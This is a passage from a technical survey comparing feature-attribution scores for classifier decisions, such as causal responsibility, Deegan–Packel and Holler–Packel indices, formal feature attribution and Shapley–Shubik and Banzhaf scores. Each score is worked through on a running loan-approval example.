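The averaging covers only the feature being scored, so the contingency can still be arbitrarily unlikely. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) gives an example with a binary feature and a second feature that has many values. The decision changes only if the first feature flips and the second takes its last value. If the second feature has 100 equally likely values, its RESP score is an appropriately low 1/200. But the first feature scores 1/4, the same as if the second had only two values, because the formula uses the one contingency that works without accounting for how rare it is.

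Urbaniak and colleagues object to this feature of actual causality in general. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another case, the match falls two hundred feet away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. A definition that requires only that some suitable contingency exist treats the two cases alike. They instead take a weighted average over the sets of facts that one might hold fixed, giving improbable sets little weight. Estimating this average is easier than searching exhaustively, but sampling can miss a rare set that reveals a real dependence.

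Stopping at the smallest workable Γ can also lower a feature's score when its influence increases. For example, a feature might have 100 equally likely values, half of which reverse the decision once one other feature has changed. Its score is then (1/2)/2 = 1/4. If the classifier changes so that one of those values also reverses the decision by itself, the search stops at the empty set, and the score falls to 1/100.

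### Smallest contrastive explanations

In the loan rule, a feature's causal responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it. The approval has three contrastive explanations: {income}, {collateral, savings} and {collateral, clean record}. Income forms an explanation alone, so its responsibility is 1. The other three features appear only in pairs, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

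This holds because, for any feature in a contrastive explanation, the explanation's other features form a contingency set. They cannot overturn the decision alone, because the explanation is minimal, but they can together with that feature. Conversely, adding a feature to one of its smallest contingency sets gives a set that can overturn the approval, so this larger set contains a contrastive explanation. Under the loan rule, removing only some of a set of assets never does more harm than removing the whole set, so no part of the contingency set can overturn the approval alone. The explanation must therefore include the feature. This converse can fail for classifiers in which one change undoes the effect of another, and a feature that is not logically relevant may then have a positive responsibility.

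Bertossi's x-Resp score avoids that possibility by making the equality part of its definition. The score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set of changes that includes the feature and reverses the decision, or 0 if no such set exists. For the loan applicant, x-Resp again gives 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2.

Biradar and colleagues defined two different indices called "responsibility". Their 2021 index is based on minimal changes and matches x-Resp for yes-or-no features. Their 2023 index uses the smallest abductive explanation instead. On the loan rule, the 2023 index gives income and collateral 1/2 each and the other two features 1/3 each, so income no longer stands out.

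### Writing interventions as logic programs

Analysts often want to exclude changes that make no sense, such as a loan applicant getting younger. Bertossi's 2020 paper does this with answer-set programs, which are lists of logical rules. A solver returns every set of facts that satisfies the rules in a suitably minimal way. In the paper, the rules describe how to alter an input step by step until the classifier assigns it a different class, and each solution contains one such altered input.

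The program starts from the original input. As long as the class stays the same, a rule picks one feature and gives it a different value. Other rules stop the process when the class changes, forbid a return to the original input, and list the features that differ from it. The classifier can be part of the program, or the program can call it as an outside function. Adapted to the loan rule, two lines of such a program would read:

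```
ent(I,C,S,R,s) :- ent(I,C,S,R,do), cls(I,C,S,R,0).
:- ent(0,C,1,R,tr).
```

The four capital letters stand for the values of income, collateral, savings and the clean record, and ":-" means "if". The first line marks an applicant "s", for "stop", if an alteration has produced that applicant ("do") and the classifier gives them class 0, a refusal. The second line is a prohibition because it has nothing before the "if". It rules out every solution that passes through an applicant with savings but no income.

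Suppose the lender knows that such people do not exist. Income then cannot change alone, because this applicant has savings. The smallest permitted change that includes income also removes the savings, so the x-Resp score of income falls from 1 to 1/2, the same as the other three features. This domain knowledge changes the ranking even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

To compute scores, the program counts the changes in each solution, and soft constraints make the solver keep only the solutions with the fewest. In one of Bertossi's examples with three features, the solver found three altered inputs, one with a single change and two with two changes. The soft constraints left only the first, which gave the changed feature a score of 1. This method finds the highest-scoring features directly but omits the rest. For the original loan rule, it would return income but not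 collateral.

By prohibiting some changes, the analyst also limits what the score can reveal. In another of Bertossi's examples, a moving company's software rejects a woman named Mary but would accept her if her record listed her as a man. Her recorded gender is a counterfactual cause of the rejection, which she and a court would want to know. If the program allowed only changes that applicants can realistically make, it would exclude this explanation.

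### The term that COUNTER shares with SHAP

Bertossi and colleagues conclude that the last level of feature i's SHAP score equals COUNTER(i)/n, where n is the number of features, provided that both scores use the same distribution. The last level of Shapley's sum over coalitions is the one coalition that contains every feature except i, and its weight is (n − 1)! 0!/n! = 1/n. The gain at that level is the model's output with every feature known, minus the expected output with every feature except i known, which is the definition of COUNTER.

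For the loan applicant, the last level contributes (1/2)/4 = 1/8, or 24/192, to the SHAP score of income. The other 59/192 comes from coalitions in which at least one other feature is unknown. The SHAP scores of collateral, savings and the clean record come entirely from the earlier levels. RESP also gives these features credit. For collateral, it does so by removing either savings or the clean record, whereas SHAP counts cases where both are unknown.

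The two scores also differ in that RESP, unlike SHAP, cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a feature counted against the outcome. With the explained outcome coded as 1, RESP subtracts an average of zeros and ones from 1 and divides the result by a positive number. Bertossi and colleagues observed negative SHAP scores in their experiments.

### Diagnosing a decision like a fault

Engineers similarly ask which parts of a broken machine must be faulty to account for its behavior. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, May 2026) connects responsibility to Reiter's theory of diagnosis. In the paper's example circuit, an AND gate combines inputs a and b, and an OR gate combines the result with input c. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0.

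The circuit model describes only normal behaviour, meaning that a gate works as designed if it is not abnormal. Assuming that both gates are normal contradicts the observed output. Dropping the assumption for the OR gate removes the contradiction, so {OR} is a diagnosis. Dropping it for the AND gate alone leaves the contradiction in place, because a normal OR gate outputs 1 when c = 1. The set {AND, OR} is also a diagnosis, but not a minimal one.

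Bertossi then treats the consistency check as a classifier. Its features record which gates are abnormal, and its output is whether those assumptions fit the observation. Changing the OR gate to abnormal changes the output from no to yes, so the OR gate is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. The AND gate has responsibility 0. Bertossi's main proposition is that, in any system whose model describes only normal behaviour, a component is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ exactly when the component and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis. A component's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it, similar to the result for contrastive explanations.

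The paper also goes in the other direction, from a classifier to a diagnosis. It assumes that the classifier works properly and treats the input values as the parts that might be abnormal, with the opposite class as the expected result. The circuit in this example computes the loan rule. The applicant has an income and savings but neither collateral nor a clean record, and the rule refuses the loan. If the collateral value is assumed to be abnormal and flipped, the rule approves the loan, so {collateral} is a diagnosis. The same is true of {clean record}. Both features have responsibility 1 for the refusal, and income and savings have 0.

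In this direction, a value labelled abnormal must flip, whereas an abnormal gate may output anything, so adding a value to a diagnosis can stop it from being one. For example, flipping both the collateral and the income leaves the applicant without an income, and the lender still refuses. The main proposition assumes that every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis, so it does not automatically apply to classifiers.

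The connection lets each field borrow the other's methods. Reiter computed diagnoses as hitting sets of conflicts, which are sets of normality assumptions that cannot all hold given the observation. For a classifier, a conflict is a sufficient set, so the relation between conflicts and diagnoses is the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. Bertossi and Babak Salimi had already used the connection to obtain algorithms for responsibility in databases. Engineers can in turn use responsibility to rank suspect components. The 2026 paper develops the links mainly through examples, all with yes-or-no variables, and leaves features with more values for later work.

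### What the smallest set leaves out

A feature's responsibility depends only on the size of its smallest contingency set, not on how many others there are. In the loan rule, collateral belongs to two contrastive explanations, while savings and the clean record belong to one each. Collateral can also replace the other two together, but neither can replace it alone. Yet all three score 1/2, which will seem wrong to anyone who expected collateral to rank second.

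Biradar and colleagues found the same effect in 2021 with a more complicated loan rule. A rejected applicant could reverse the decision by changing age and purpose, age and credit score, bank balance and credit score, or age and bank balance. Age appears in three of these four pairs and purpose in only one, but every feature has responsibility 1/2. When they removed two of the approval rules, only two of the pairs remained, but the responsibility of age was still 1/2.

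Azúa and Bertossi report a starker case from databases. The query tests whether a path leads from a to b, and the data contain three separate paths, with one, two and three links. All six links have responsibility 1/3, because a link becomes decisive only after one link has been deleted from each of the other two paths. Their causal-effect score instead measures how much a link's presence raises the probability of a path when each of the other links is present with probability 1/2. The score is 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link in the two-link path and 0.09 for each link in the three-link path.

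Counting can also mislead. Biradar and colleagues compare a feature that can reverse the decision alone with one that can do so only in a pair, but has three possible partners. An index that adds up 1/size over all minimal sets of changes gives the first feature 1 and the second 3/2, so the second ranks higher. Responsibility gives them 1 and 1/2. Biradar and colleagues do not choose among the indices. For an applicant who wants to know how close a feature came to deciding the outcome, the smallest set is enough, and other sets of the same size add little. The tie between collateral and savings matters more to someone who wants to rank all the features, because responsibility discards information contained in the list of contrastive explanations.

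## Scores that count minimal sufficient sets

Another family of scores is based on abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision, whereas causal responsibility is based on the changes that could overturn it. Biradar and colleagues defined three such scores in 2023. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) independently defined two of them under other names.

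### The case for counting explanations

The full list of abductive explanations determines which sets of features guarantee a decision, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one of these explanations. The contrastive explanations follow from the list by duality. Biradar and colleagues define an aggregator as a function that uses only this list to assign each feature a number. Unlike SHAP scores, which summarise averages, these numbers summarise proven guarantees.

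A practical advantage of these scores over SHAP is that they don't require anyone to choose a distribution. Abductive explanations cover every combination of values, so they and any score computed from them stay the same however common each feature is. But Yu and colleagues admit that some combinations never occur in practice, and that an explanation that has to hold for them too may be longer than a reader needs.

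Yu and colleagues illustrate why a score is needed using a model that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000. The model adds the outputs of three small decision trees and predicts "less" if the sum is negative. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the sum is −0.41. This prediction has two abductive explanations: education with working hours, and education with marital status. They are the same size, so there is no obvious reason to give him one rather than the other. Counting ranks education first because it appears in both explanations, while the other two features appear in one each. SHAP and LIME did not rank education first, and both gave some weight to a feature that appears in neither explanation.

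The example also shows that the count ignores how narrowly an explanation guarantees the prediction. With only education and working hours fixed, the sum can rise as high as −0.001, so the prediction barely holds in the worst case. The explanation still counts in full because the guarantee holds.

### Three ways to count

Let A be the set of all abductive explanations of an instance, and Aᵢ the set of those that contain feature i. The three scores are:

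- Holler–Packel index: HP(i) = |Aᵢ|, the number of explanations that contain the feature.
- Deegan–Packel index: DP(i) = Σ 1/|S|, with the sum running over all S ∈ Aᵢ, so that an explanation with two features counts 1/2 and one with five counts 1/5.
- Responsibility index: R(i) = max 1/|S| over all S ∈ Aᵢ, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. It is 0 if there is no such explanation.

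Dividing the first score by |A| gives what Yu and colleagues call formal feature attribution (FFA), the proportion of explanations that contain the feature. Dividing the second by |A| gives their weighted FFA. They argue that even a non-expert can understand FFA, since it is just a percentage. If we pick an abductive explanation at random, FFA is the probability that it contains the feature. If we then pick a feature at random from that explanation, weighted FFA is the probability that we pick the one being scored. The weighted scores therefore add up to 1, while the FFA scores add up to the average size of an explanation.

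The first two indices come from voting theory, where a minimal winning coalition is a group of voters who win together but would lose if any one of them left. According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), John Deegan and Edward Packel based their 1978 index on these coalitions alone, unlike the earlier Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices. If features are the voters and a sufficient set is a winning coalition, the minimal winning coalitions are the abductive explanations. Manfred Holler's index, which he developed further with Packel, counts the same coalitions without regard to their size. Biradar and colleagues report that earlier work on explanations had already used this count as a rule of thumb called "hit rate".

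The loan approval has two abductive explanations, {income, collateral} and {income, savings, clean record}.

| Feature | Holler–Packel | FFA | Deegan–Packel | Weighted FFA | Responsibility index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 2 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| collateral | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| savings | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| clean record | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Only the Deegan–Packel index, with or without the division, gives the order that most people would expect. Holler–Packel puts collateral level with savings, although collateral needs only an income beside it and savings need a clean record as well. The responsibility index puts income level with collateral, although no guarantee works without an income. (Published values sometimes differ by a constant factor. Létoffé and colleagues score this same rule and print responsibility values half as large as their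 own definition gives, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

Biradar and colleagues score the features of a refused loan application that has three abductive explanations: age with credit score, age with bank balance, and bank balance with credit score and purpose. Holler–Packel gives age, bank balance and credit score 2 each, and the responsibility index gives them 1/2 each. Deegan–Packel gives age 1 and the other two 5/6, because both explanations that contain age have only two features. When the lender adopts a different rule under which only the first two explanations remain, the bank balance's Holler–Packel score falls from 2 to 1 and its Deegan–Packel score from 5/6 to 1/2, while its responsibility index stays at 1/2. Biradar and colleagues regard all three indices as informative and do not favour any of them.

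### Why the responsibility index is not causal responsibility

The responsibility index uses the smallest set that guarantees the decision, so it does not measure causal responsibility despite its name. The 2021 index of Biradar and colleagues instead used the smallest set of changes that overturns the decision.

A feature has causal responsibility 1 if changing it alone can overturn the decision, but a responsibility index of 1 if its value alone guarantees the decision. For 1 OR 1, each value is enough by itself, so the index is 1 for both, while causal responsibility is 1/2. For 1 AND 1, both values are needed, so the index is 1/2 for each, while causal responsibility is 1. In the loan approval, income has causal responsibility 1 but an index of 1/2, because it guarantees approval only when combined with collateral or some other support.

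In an election with eleven voters, any six votes for a candidate guarantee victory. Each winning vote therefore has an index of 1/6 whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5, so the index, unlike causal responsibility, doesn't show whether a vote was decisive. The two counting scores depend on the margin. An 11–0 result has 462 abductive explanations, and each vote appears in 252 of them, so its FFA is 6/11. In a 6–5 result, the six winning votes form the only explanation, so each has an FFA of 1.

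The two measures differ in the same way under the new rule in the refused application. Lowering the applicant's age alone would lead to approval, so age has causal responsibility 1. But age guarantees the refusal only together with the bank balance or the credit score, so its index is 1/2, the same as theirs. An applicant could not learn from these equal indices what stood in the way of approval.

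### The axioms behind each score

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three scores is the only aggregator that meets a certain list of conditions. Four conditions determine the Holler–Packel index:

- Minimal monotonicity: if a feature keeps all its abductive explanations and perhaps gains more, its score does not fall. If it has exactly the same explanations in two instances, it has the same score in both.
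- Symmetry: renumbering the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature in no abductive explanation scores 0.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to a prescribed total, which here is the sum of |Aᵢ| over all features.

The Deegan–Packel index also meets the first three conditions, and it is the only index that meets all the conditions when the prescribed total is |A|, the number of explanations.

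The proof for Deegan–Packel is by induction on the number of explanations. If there is only one explanation, T, features outside T score 0 by the null-feature condition. Those inside T have equal scores by symmetry, and the total is 1, so each scores 1/|T|. If there are several explanations, consider a feature that is missing from at least one of them. There is another rule and instance whose only explanations are the ones that contain this feature. That instance has fewer explanations, so the feature's score there is determined by the induction hypothesis, and minimal monotonicity implies that its score in the original instance is the same. The remaining features appear in every explanation and are interchangeable, so they share the rest of the total equally.

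On the loan rule, collateral scores 1/2, the same as if {income, collateral} were the only explanation. Savings and the clean record similarly score 1/3 each from {income, savings, clean record}. The scores must total 2 because there are two explanations, so income gets 2 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 5/6. With the Holler–Packel total of 5, the same steps give every feature except income a score of 1, which leaves 2 for income.

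The choice between the two indices therefore depends on the case for each prescribed total. The Deegan–Packel total has a natural interpretation, in which each explanation has one unit of credit and its features share it equally. The Holler–Packel total is the sum of the Holler–Packel scores, so prescribing it comes close to assuming the answer. Biradar and colleagues (2021) use a scaled version of this total for sets of changes and concede that its value is "not intuitively obvious".

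The theorems also apply only to the raw scores, not to the proportions. If {1, 2} is the only explanation, features 1 and 2 each have a weighted FFA of 1/2. If {3, 4} also becomes an explanation, the weighted FFA of features 1 and 2 falls to 1/4, which violates minimal monotonicity because the explanations that contain them have not changed. Biradar and colleagues prove that any aggregator whose scores always add up to 1 must violate at least one of the first three conditions.

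The responsibility index needs a different list. It shares symmetry and the null-feature condition, and adds three others:

- Minimum size monotonicity: the smaller a feature's smallest explanation, the higher its score, or at least no lower. If the smallest explanations have equal sizes, so do the scores.
- Unit efficiency: a feature whose only explanation consists of itself alone scores 1.
- Contraction: if an analyst merges several logically relevant features into one, the merged feature scores no more than the originals did together. It scores exactly as much if the originals formed a smallest explanation for each of them.

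For example, merging income and collateral gives a feature that guarantees approval by itself and scores 1, the sum of the two original scores, as contraction requires. Merging savings with the clean record gives a feature that scores 1/2, less than their combined 2/3. The proof uses the first kind of merger. Suppose an instance has one explanation, with k features. Merging them all gives a feature that scores 1, so the original scores must add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/k. Minimum size monotonicity then extends this to every other instance, because the score depends only on the size of the smallest explanation.

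Merging features can also change a ranking. Savings and the clean record each rank below collateral on the responsibility index, but merging them produces a feature that ties with collateral. As Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues point out in *Dimensions of Power* (2026), regrouping the players defines a new game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable.

The Deegan–Packel index is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition's worth is the number of abductive explanations it contains. Each explanation S adds 1 to the worth of every coalition that includes all its members, and Shapley's axioms divide that 1 equally, giving each member 1/|S|. Summing these shares over all the explanations gives the index. Biradar and colleagues rule out the Shapley value as an aggregator because its formula needs sets other than the abductive explanations, which is true of the usual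 games but not of this one. In this game, adding collateral to income, savings and a clean record raises the worth from 1 to 2, because it completes a second abductive explanation. In a game that gives every sufficient set a worth of 1, adding collateral leaves the worth unchanged.

*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) proves a general version of this result for database queries. The counterpart of an abductive explanation is a minimal support, a smallest set of rows that makes the query's answer true. A row's score is a weighted sum over the minimal supports that contain it, where each support's weight depends on its size. Every score of this form is the Shapley value of some game.

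### Two awkward rankings

Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which they find the Holler–Packel ranking plainly wrong. The abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 each score 2, while feature 1 scores 1, even though it guarantees the decision by itself.

The objection is convincing. As long as feature 1 keeps its value, no change to the other features can overturn the decision, so feature 1 belongs to every contrastive explanation. This holds however common or rare each feature is. Features 2 to 5 score higher because they appear in two explanations that are nearly the same, differing only in whether they include feature 6 or feature 7. The Holler–Packel score still correctly answers the narrower question of how often a feature would appear if software returned one of the three explanations at random, but few people who ask for the most important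 feature mean that.

Yu and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They introduced weighted FFA because a feature in many explanations of size two is arguably more important than one in equally many explanations of size ten. In the example, Deegan–Packel gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 only 2/5. Létoffé and colleagues report that simple examples with clearly unsatisfactory Deegan–Packel scores are harder to find, but a small change to their own example produces one. If six features could fill the last place instead of two, feature 2 would appear in six explanations of size five and score 6/5, more than feature 1. Feature 2 can therefore still outrank feature 1 when explanations are weighted by size, although it takes more near-duplicates.

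Létoffé and colleagues' second example concerns the responsibility index. One explanation is {1, 8}, and the other ten each consist of feature 2 and two of the features 3 to 7. (The printed list repeats {2, 5, 6}, evidently in place of {2, 6, 7}.) The index gives features 1 and 8 a score of 1/2 each and feature 2 only 1/3. Létoffé and colleagues consider it apparent that feature 2 matters more, since it appears in ten explanations. Two other indices do rank it higher. Holler–Packel gives feature 2 a score of 10 and features 1 and 8 a score of 1 each, while Deegan–Packel gives them 10/3 and 1/2.

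This intuition is less secure. The ten explanations together require feature 2 and at least two of five others. Whether feature 2 matters more than feature 1 depends on how common the other features are. Suppose a lender approves exactly the applicants who meet this condition or have features 1 and 8, and each feature is independently present in half of all applicants. The chance of approval is then 55%. It rises to 86% for an applicant known to have feature 2, but only to 70% for one known to have feature 1. If each feature is instead present in one applicant in ten, the order reverses. The chance of approval rises from 2% to 9% with feature 2 and to 11% with feature 1. This is because feature 1 needs only one other feature while feature 2 needs two, and when features are rare, that outweighs feature 2's wider choice of other features.

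The abductive explanations contain no information about how common the features are, so they cannot be used to determine which ranking is right. The responsibility index is also useful here, because an applicant who must document each feature they rely on can prove a right to approval with two documents if they use feature 1, but needs three if they use feature 2.

Bienvenu and colleagues propose two principles for comparing the scores. Other things being equal, a row should score higher if it appears in smaller minimal supports, and also if it appears in more of them. Holler–Packel breaks the first principle on the loan rule, where it gives collateral and savings the same score because each appears in one explanation, even though those explanations differ in size. The responsibility index breaks the second. If the explanations are {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {7, 9}, it gives features 5 and 7 the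 same score, even though feature 7 appears in two explanations and feature 5 in only one. Deegan–Packel satisfies both principles in these cases.

Neither principle settles the two awkward examples, in which one feature has the smaller explanation and the other has more explanations. Any score must therefore weigh the size of explanations against their number. Under Holler–Packel, an explanation of size two counts as much as one of size three, and under Deegan–Packel it counts one and a half times as much. Under the responsibility index, no number of size-three explanations can match it. The family of scores that Bienvenu and colleagues define allows many other weightings. Naudot and colleagues describe the choice of a power index for a given explanation task as understudied, and voting theorists have not agreed on a universal index.

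Whatever the rate, both counting scores can also depend on how the data are recorded, because this can change the number of explanations. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies FFA to simple machines that read a string of symbols, and calls it an unbiased measure of each feature's influence. FFA does treat all explanations equally, but that doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose the lender keeps savings in two columns that always agree, and the rule accepts either one. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. But the definition of a sufficient set also covers inputs in which the columns disagree, so the approval now has three abductive explanations: income with collateral, income with a clean record and the first savings column, and income with a clean record and the second savings column. The clean record's Holler–Packel score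 rises from 1 to 2 and its Deegan–Packel score from 1/3 to 2/3, so it overtakes collateral on both indices.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such links between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, and proposes definitions that discard them. The extra savings column does not cause this problem for the responsibility index, because the smallest explanation containing each feature is the same size as before. Collateral stays at 1/2 and the clean record at 1/3.

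## Scores that count how often a feature makes a set sufficient

Scores that count only abductive explanations leave out every sufficient set that contains an unnecessary feature. For example, income, collateral and savings guarantee the loan, but the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices don't count this set because income and collateral are enough without the savings. Létoffé and colleagues count such sets as well. They keep Shapley's formula, which SHAP also uses, but change the game so that a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise.

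### Features as voters

As with the counting indices, a sufficient set corresponds to a winning coalition, whose members can pass a motion even when everyone else votes no. The features outside the set correspond to the voters who vote no, because they may take even the values least favorable to the decision.

The loan rule can be written as a vote. Income gets three votes, collateral two, and savings and the clean record one each, and approval requires five of the seven. The coalitions that reach five votes are exactly the five sufficient sets.

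A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to their influence, since a member with many votes may rarely change the outcome. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring power instead by "the chance he has of being critical to the success of a winning coalition", a phrase that Létoffé and colleagues adopt for features. A feature i is critical for a sufficient set S if S without i is no longer sufficient. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) justify rewarding critical features on the grounds that fixing one turns a set that did not guarantee the decision into one that does.

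Létoffé and colleagues foresee the objection that explanations need not imitate voting. They answer that SHAP's game gives unsatisfactory results. That counts against SHAP's game, but it doesn't show that the sufficiency game is better than the other alternatives. The better argument for the sufficiency game is that some readers want to know what guaranteed a decision, and the game measures that directly.

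### The two scores on the loan rule

Adding a feature to a set never lowers its worth in this game, because every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient. The gain from adding feature i is therefore 1 if i is critical for the enlarged set and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula then reduces to a sum over the sets S for which i is critical:

SS(i) = Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!

This is the Shapley–Shubik score. The Banzhaf score, named after John Banzhaf's 1965 voting index, gives all these sets the same weight. It is the number of sets for which i is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of sets that contain i.

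| Sufficient set | Critical features | Shapley–Shubik weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, collateral | income, collateral | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| income, collateral, savings | income, collateral | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| income, collateral, clean record | income, collateral | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| income, savings, clean record | income, savings, clean record | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| all four | income | 1/4 | 1/8 |

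Income is critical for all five sets, so its Shapley–Shubik score is 4/12 + 1/4 = 7/12. Collateral is critical for three sets and scores 1/4, while savings and the clean record are each critical for one set and score 1/12 each. The Banzhaf scores, in the same order, are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Both scores rank the features in the order most people would expect.

A feature's Shapley–Shubik score is also the probability that adding it leads to approval, if we start with an applicant who has nothing and add the four features one at a time in random order. Adding the income leads to approval in 14 of the 24 orders, the collateral in 6, and the savings and the clean record in 2 each, so the scores are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. The SHAP scores came from the same procedure, except that it started with a random applicant, who might already qualify. SHAP would therefore return the Shapley–Shubik scores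 if its background data contained only the applicant who has nothing.

This shortcut works because having a feature never hurts under the loan rule, so the same applicant is the worst case for every set. Other models have no such input. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. The sufficiency game therefore gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while Shapley values computed against the single background input (0, 0) give them 0 and 1.

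The two voting scores differ in how they weight coalitions of different sizes. Naudot and colleagues give an example with eight players, where the Shapley score gives the empty coalition a weight of 1/8 and each coalition of three a weight of 1/280, while the Banzhaf score gives each of these coalitions a weight of 1/128.

Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to 1, so they are easy to read as shares but don't show how much redundancy there is. In the earlier examples of the three-member committee and the light with three switches, each member and each switch scores 1/3, although the motion needs only two votes and the light needs all three switches. The Banzhaf scores do differ, at 1/2 for each member and 1/4 for each switch.

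### Why sets with spare features matter

If we counted only the two minimal sets, income would be critical twice and every other feature once. This is the Holler–Packel result, in which collateral ties with savings. Including the two sets with one spare feature breaks the tie, because collateral is critical for both, while the spare feature, savings or a clean record, is not. Only income is critical for the set of all four features, since losing income alone would overturn the approval.

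For Shapley's formula to give a sensible ranking, the game must assign a worth of 1 to sufficient sets that contain unnecessary features, not only to minimal ones. If only the two abductive explanations were worth 1, adding collateral to {income, savings, clean record} would lower the set's worth from 1 to 0. The scores would then be 1/6 for income, −1/6 for collateral and 0 for the other two features, which makes no sense as a ranking.

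The Shapley–Shubik score also avoids one of the awkward rankings that the counting scores produce. When the abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, Holler–Packel ranks feature 2 above feature 1, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the decision. Shapley–Shubik ranks feature 1 higher, with a score of 17/21 compared with 3/70 for feature 2.

Duplicate data still affect Shapley–Shubik scores, but less than they affect the two counting indices. If the lender keeps savings in two columns and accepts either, the clean record overtakes collateral on both of those indices. Its Shapley–Shubik score rises only from 1/12 to 7/60, which is still below collateral's score, which falls from 1/4 to 1/5.

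### The similarity game

Létoffé and colleagues also describe a proposal halfway between SHAP and the sufficiency game. A set is worth the probability that the decision stays the same when its features are fixed and the others vary:

v(S) = P( f(x) = c | the features in S have the instance's values )

A set is sufficient exactly when this probability is 1, provided every input has some chance of occurring. For the loan approval, the similarity scores equal the SHAP scores, because the output is 1 exactly when the decision is the same.

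The difference appears with three or more classes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income, refers applicants to a manager if they have only collateral, and refuses everyone else. An applicant with both features is approved. SHAP needs numbers for the three outcomes, and the analyst might code approval as 1, refusal as 0 and referral as 1/2. Income then scores 5/16 and collateral 1/16. If the analyst codes referral as 2, the scores become −1/4 and 1/4, although the lender's decisions haven't changed. The similarity game gives 1/2 and 0 under any coding, and it works for classes that have no natural order. SHAP gives the same scores if the output is instead yes or no, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for anything else.

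Létoffé and colleagues modified the SHAP software in this way and tested it on six small decision trees from earlier criticism of SHAP, all with more than two classes. The original software scored some logically irrelevant feature higher in absolute value than a logically relevant one in 43 of the 112 instances, and the modified version did so in none.

The similarity game can still give logically irrelevant features a nonzero score. For example, the lender refuses the applicant who has collateral, savings and a clean record because they have no income. Knowing only that the applicant has collateral lowers the probability of refusal from 11/16 to 1/2, and collateral scores −13/192. In the sufficiency game, income scores 1 and the other three features score 0.

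### Numerical outputs

A model that predicts a price or a temperature has no classes, so Létoffé and colleagues treat two of its outputs as the same decision if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. A set of features is then sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within δ of the original, whatever values the other features take. The rest of the method is unchanged.

The scores can depend on the tolerance. In one of their examples, the output is 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise it is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), with a tolerance below 1/2, only the first feature guarantees the output, so the Shapley–Shubik scores are 1 and 0. From 1/2 up to 3/2, either feature alone is enough, so each scores 1/2. From 3/2 upwards, every output counts as the same, so both features score 0.

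Raising the tolerance can shift credit toward one feature and then back. Take the linear model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 at (1/2, 1/3), with both features between −1 and 1. Below a tolerance of 3, the guarantee requires both features, and each scores 1/2. From 3 up to 4, the second feature is enough alone and scores 1. From 4 up to 5, either feature is enough, and each scores 1/2 again. The SHAP scores are 1 and −1, which show that the features affect the output in opposite directions. Scores from the sufficiency game cannot show this because they are never negative.

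### Credit for sets that are not yet sufficient

Income, collateral and savings are each worth 0 alone in the sufficiency game. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, call this kind of test coarse-grained, because one insufficient set may come much closer to a guarantee than another. Their AxFi scores measure how close a set comes by counting adversarial examples. An adversarial example here is an input that gets a different class and differs from the instance in exactly the features of one contrastive explanation. Fixing any one of those features at the instance's value rules the input out.

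Let Y₁, …, Yₘ be the contrastive explanations and wₖ the number of adversarial examples that belong to Yₖ. The worth of a set S is

v(S) = (1/m) Σ wₖ, with the sum running over every k for which S and Yₖ share a feature

Applying Shapley's formula to this game gives

AxFi(i) = (1/m) Σ wₖ / |Yₖ|, with the sum running over every Yₖ that contains i

The score divides wₖ by |Yₖ| because the first feature of Yₖ to be added receives all of wₖ, and each feature of Yₖ is equally likely to be first. The Banzhaf version divides by 2^(|Yₖ| − 1) instead.

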